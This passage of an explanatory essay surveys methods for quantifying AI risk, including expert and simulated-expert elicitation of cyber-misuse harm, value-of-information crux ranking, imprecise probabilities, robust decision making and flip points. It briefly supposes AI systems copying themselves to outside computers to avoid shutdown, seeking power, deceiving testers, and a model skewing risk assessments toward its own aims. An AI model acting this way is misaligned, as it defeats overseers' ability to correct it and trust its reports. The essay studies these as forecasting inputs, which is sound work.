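| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $50 million | $173 million |

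The harm rises about three and a half times, although no parameter rises by more than 60%. A critic who rejects only the higher success rate can put 5% back into the calculation and get $108 million.

The experts use the IDEA protocol to answer questions of a set form: if a given task is the hardest one that an AI can do reliably (more than nine times in ten), how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that AI could, for example, write a certain kind of malware? The simulation takes all the values for each run from a single expert, so it never combines one person's pessimism with another's optimism, which the synthetic forecasts in the Future Fund essay did.

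*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For one of these, ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI capability, so a full set of answers meant 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. According to the methodology paper, one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore also used five simulated experts, who covered all nine scenarios. These were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional backgrounds written into their instructions.

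In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected harm above the level without AI. No single parameter explained the increase across the scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

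Publishing the parts also exposed answers that made little sense. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a smaller increase for an AI that could do a harder task, even though their instructions specified that it could do the easier ones too.

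In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall came from how they stated their ranges. For quantities, the model calculates the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI an attack most likely costs $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $30 million and an average of $6.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely cost is $2.5 million, with a range of $1 million to $5 million and an average of $2.7 million. The expert thinks AI makes the typical attack worse, but the model's estimate of average harm falls by more than half because the expert forgot about rare disasters. Nobody would have noticed this mistake in a single overall estimate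 of AI risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, so the models probably understate risks that come mainly from rare extreme events. The models also leave out some connections. For example, an attack that succeeds more often will probably attract more attempts. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent.

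These problems grow as the subject moves from cybercrime to existential catastrophe. Ransomware has a history from before AI could help attackers, so the researchers could start from that. Losing control of an AI has no equivalent without AI, and there is no record of past cases.

### Finding the questions worth answering

Forecasters can also list the future events that would change their minds and rank them by value of information, which is how much they expect to change their forecast after learning whether each event happened.

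Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 evaluators will catch an AI copying itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. These figures are coherent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. She expects the result to move her estimate by an average of 8 percentage points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5).

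Researchers usually measure how much uncertainty the answer would remove. They use entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With q as the chance that the answer is yes, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define:

value of information = H(current forecast) − q × H(forecast if yes) − (1 − q) × H(forecast if no)

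For the forecaster, this is 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286, or 0.064 bits. The maximum is 0.469 bits, for a question that settles whether the catastrophe will happen, so this question has about 14% of the maximum value.

An event that would change her estimate more can have much less value. Suppose another event would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its value is about 0.5% of the maximum, because it almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely change her estimate. A likelihood ratio alone doesn't show this, because it doesn't account for how probable the event is.

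The Forecasting Research Institute used value of information to look for better questions about AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the probability that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

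The table compares the five best interview questions with the two best from a set of popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

| Question | Where it came from | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
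| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success at "superalignment", or controlling superhuman AI | Websites | 0.28% |
| Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |

The precise version of the second question covers events such as AI systems freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

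Even so, the best question has only about 6% of the maximum value, so nearly all of the superforecasters' uncertainty would remain once they knew the answer. It also scores well partly because large-scale deaths from AI would already be a step towards the outcome, which would leave little time to act. The eight superforecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk. The concerned experts found other questions valuable, including whether AI with human-level abilities that reliably does what people want will exist by 2070.

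The process took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews, and the superforecasters made their forecasts very quickly. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they will change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether those predictions were accurate. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to give two probabilities of near-extinction for some of the best questions, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't.

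A list of cruxes may still not show why people disagree. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so ranking the same events may not capture the difference. It suggests filling in one's own probabilities for someone else's breakdown of a problem, as Carlsmith's reviewers did with his six steps.

### Ranges in place of points

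A forecaster who says 2.4% may not believe in the second digit, or even the first. Imprecise probabilities, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in a 1991 book, represent a credence as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.5% to 10%. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule to each one and reports the resulting range. Some AI risk analysts already do something simpler. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes one proposed method, which sorts risks into broad bands that each span orders of magnitude.

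Evidence can never narrow a range of priors that covers every probability between 0 and 100%, because for any likelihood ratio some priors are extreme enough that their posteriors stay near each end. Anyone using a range must therefore still exclude some priors by judgement.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a deeper objection in a 2010 paper, "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp". Suppose someone's credence in an event is the range from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her bet A, which loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Immediately afterwards he offers bet B, which wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows from the start that he will offer both.

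| Probability of the event | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 50% | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Taking both bets earns $5 whatever happens, so turning both down is a mistake. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But some probabilities in her range make A a bad bet, and others make B a bad bet. If she is allowed to decline any bet that looks bad on some probability in her range, she may decline both.

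A government that uses a range of 0.5 to 10% for the risk of AI catastrophe might reject a safety rule because the risk could be as low as 0.5%, then reject a useful AI system because the risk could be as high as 10%. If it had settled on any one figure, it might have made at least one of those choices differently.

One reply is that a sensible person plans ahead. Suppose she judges each option by its worst expected value across the range. If she has taken A, she will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5, while the worst expected value of A alone is −$5. If she has declined A, she will decline B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50. She can foresee this, so she takes A and gets the $5. A critic can object that B is then worth taking only if she already holds A, even though A pays the same whether or not she takes B. But insurance works the same way, since a fire policy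 is worth more to someone who owns a house.

The philosopher Sarah Moss gave another reply in "Credal Dilemmas". She argued that a person with imprecise credences may act on one probability in her range, then change her mind and act on another, much as someone torn between two duties might. Declining both bets could then result from a reasonable change of mind. This defends the person's rationality, but a regulator that behaved this way would do little to reassure the public. The planning reply is more useful for policy because an agency can review its decisions together.

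Ranges also make large models harder to run. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that imprecise probabilities represent uncertainty well, but reject them partly because the calculations can be demanding.

### Policies that hold up under many priors

In robust decision making, analysts take the range as given and look for a policy that performs acceptably across all of it. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed the method in the early 2000s. Analysts list the available policies and the uncertain quantities, then calculate how each policy performs in many possible futures. They identify the conditions in which a promising policy fails, modify the policy and run the calculations again. American water planners used the method around 2012 to test ways of managing the Colorado River under thousands of combinations of rainfall and demand.

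One way to compare policies is by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. In the example below, releasing an AI system has a utility of +10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while a ban has a utility of 0. Testing the system before release lowers utility by 2 and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 90%. Each cell gives the expected utility, with the regret in brackets.

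| Risk without testing | Release now | Test, then release | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 (0) | 7.9 (1.1) | 0 (9.0) |
| 1% | −0.1 (7.1) | 7.0 (0) | 0 (7.0) |
| 10% | −91 (91) | −2.1 (2.1) | 0 (0) |
| Largest regret | 91 | 2.1 | 9.0 |

Testing is the best policy in only one of the three rows, but it is never far from the best, so people who disagree a hundredfold about the risk could all accept it. But if testing cut the risk by only 80%, its largest regret would be 12.2 and the ban would look more robust. The method reduces the need to agree on a prior, but makes the effectiveness of each policy more important. Analysts still have to choose which futures to include, and adding a risk of 50% to the table would favour the ban.

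*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, recommends a similar attitude to AI forecasts. It compares them to the scenarios used by defence planners, who prepare for a conflict without first agreeing how likely it is. It also recommends deciding in advance which developments should lead to a new assessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Finally, it recommends forecasts that depend on policy, because a 20% chance of an event is of little use to an official who doesn't know whether their decision would change it.

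### Publishing the flip point

Analysts can separate the probability from the utilities by publishing the flip point, the probability at which the recommended decision changes. They calculate it from the gains and losses they have assumed. When the choice is whether to release a system, the flip point is the highest risk worth taking, and it falls as the assumed loss grows.

| Value of catastrophe | Flip point, if success is +10 and refusing is 0 |
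|---|---|
| −100 | 9.1% |
| −1,000 | 0.99% |
| −10,000 | 0.1% |

If an analyst publishes a table of losses next to an estimate of the risk, readers who disagree with either can substitute their own figures and see whether the decision changes.

Doctors already separate the estimate of a risk from the decision about when to act on it. A formula estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and a guideline sets the level of risk at which to offer treatment. In 2014 NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, lowered its threshold for offering statins from 20% to 10%. Millions more people qualified, although their risk hadn't changed. Anyone who objected could see that NICE had changed its view of costs and benefits rather than its estimate of the risk.

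For AI, the separation will be less clean. Defining a catastrophe already involves value judgements, as the different versions of P(doom) show, and some people would refuse to put a number on the loss of humanity. An analyst can also choose the losses to get the flip point they want. But if the table includes several loss values, a reader can at least see how extreme the assumptions must be to support a given decision.

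### Language models as experts

Most of these methods need more expert time than is available, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts. The cyber-risk models are the most developed example. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants had concerns about this, but many wanted to see whether it could work because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

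The most basic reservation is that nobody has shown that simulated experts' absolute numbers are right, though their estimates have been consistent with each other and have changed in the expected direction. Comparing them with human answers is only a partial test, because human groups also disagree. In the methodology paper's checks, the simulated experts gave similar answers when the same AI systems' scores came from two different benchmarks, but a badly biased estimator could also pass this consistency test.

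Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that language models are biased towards situations that their training data cover well, and that different models give different answers. Several personas based on one model may also share its errors. In the cyber study, the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' and didn't improve in a second round. Five similar answers from copies of Claude are therefore weaker evidence than five from people who have worked in different places.

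Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when people use language models to assess AI risk, since the models are the kind of system being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is helping to evaluate AI and give answers that serve other aims. The concern is greatest where there are few real events against which to check the answers, as with existential risk. Policymakers may also not accept a language model's forecast, even an accurate one, because models lack the institutional standing of human experts. Rather than avoiding the models, Jackson and colleagues recommend putting them through the same structured process as human experts, with people overseeing the results.

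Language models could also propose cruxes, which would reduce the need for interviews. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They asked each model to suggest an event that would be settled within a 30-day period, then measured how much the market price moved when it was settled. More capable models did better, but even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Newer models may do better. The test also relies on market prices, and there is no trustworthy market price for human extinction.

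### One estimate written out in full

The following entry combines these methods, using invented numbers. The decision-makers are a group of governments that could jointly halt development of more capable AI.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Date | By the end of 2050 |
| Condition | Companies may keep developing more capable AI under present rules |
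| Prior | 1%, with a range of 0.1 to 4%, from reference classes such as past inventions and species that met a more capable rival |
| Evidence for | AI systems have deceived their testers: likelihood ratio 3 (range 1.5 to 5) |
| Evidence against | Developers have tightened precautions after small incidents: likelihood ratio 0.8 (range 0.5 to 1) |
| Estimate | 2.4%, with a range of 0.08 to 17% |
| Utilities | Development goes well +10, catastrophe −1,000, halt 0; a halt removes the risk |
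| Flip point | 0.99%: halt above it, allow development below it |

Assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 2.4 to 99, which is a probability of 2.4%. The range runs from the result with the lowest prior and ratios to the result with the highest.

The recommendation at the central estimate is to halt, but it isn't robust because the range extends well below the flip point. With a combined ratio of 2.4, the recommendation holds for anyone whose prior is above about 0.4%. If a halt removed only half of the risk, the flip point would rise to about 2%, and the case for a halt would be marginal.

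A colleague who accepts the entry's evidence and utilities but starts from a prior of 0.1% gets an estimate of 0.24% and would allow development. An official who accepts the 2.4% estimate but rates a catastrophe at −100 has a flip point of 9.1% and would also allow it. Either would switch to a halt after new evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 4.
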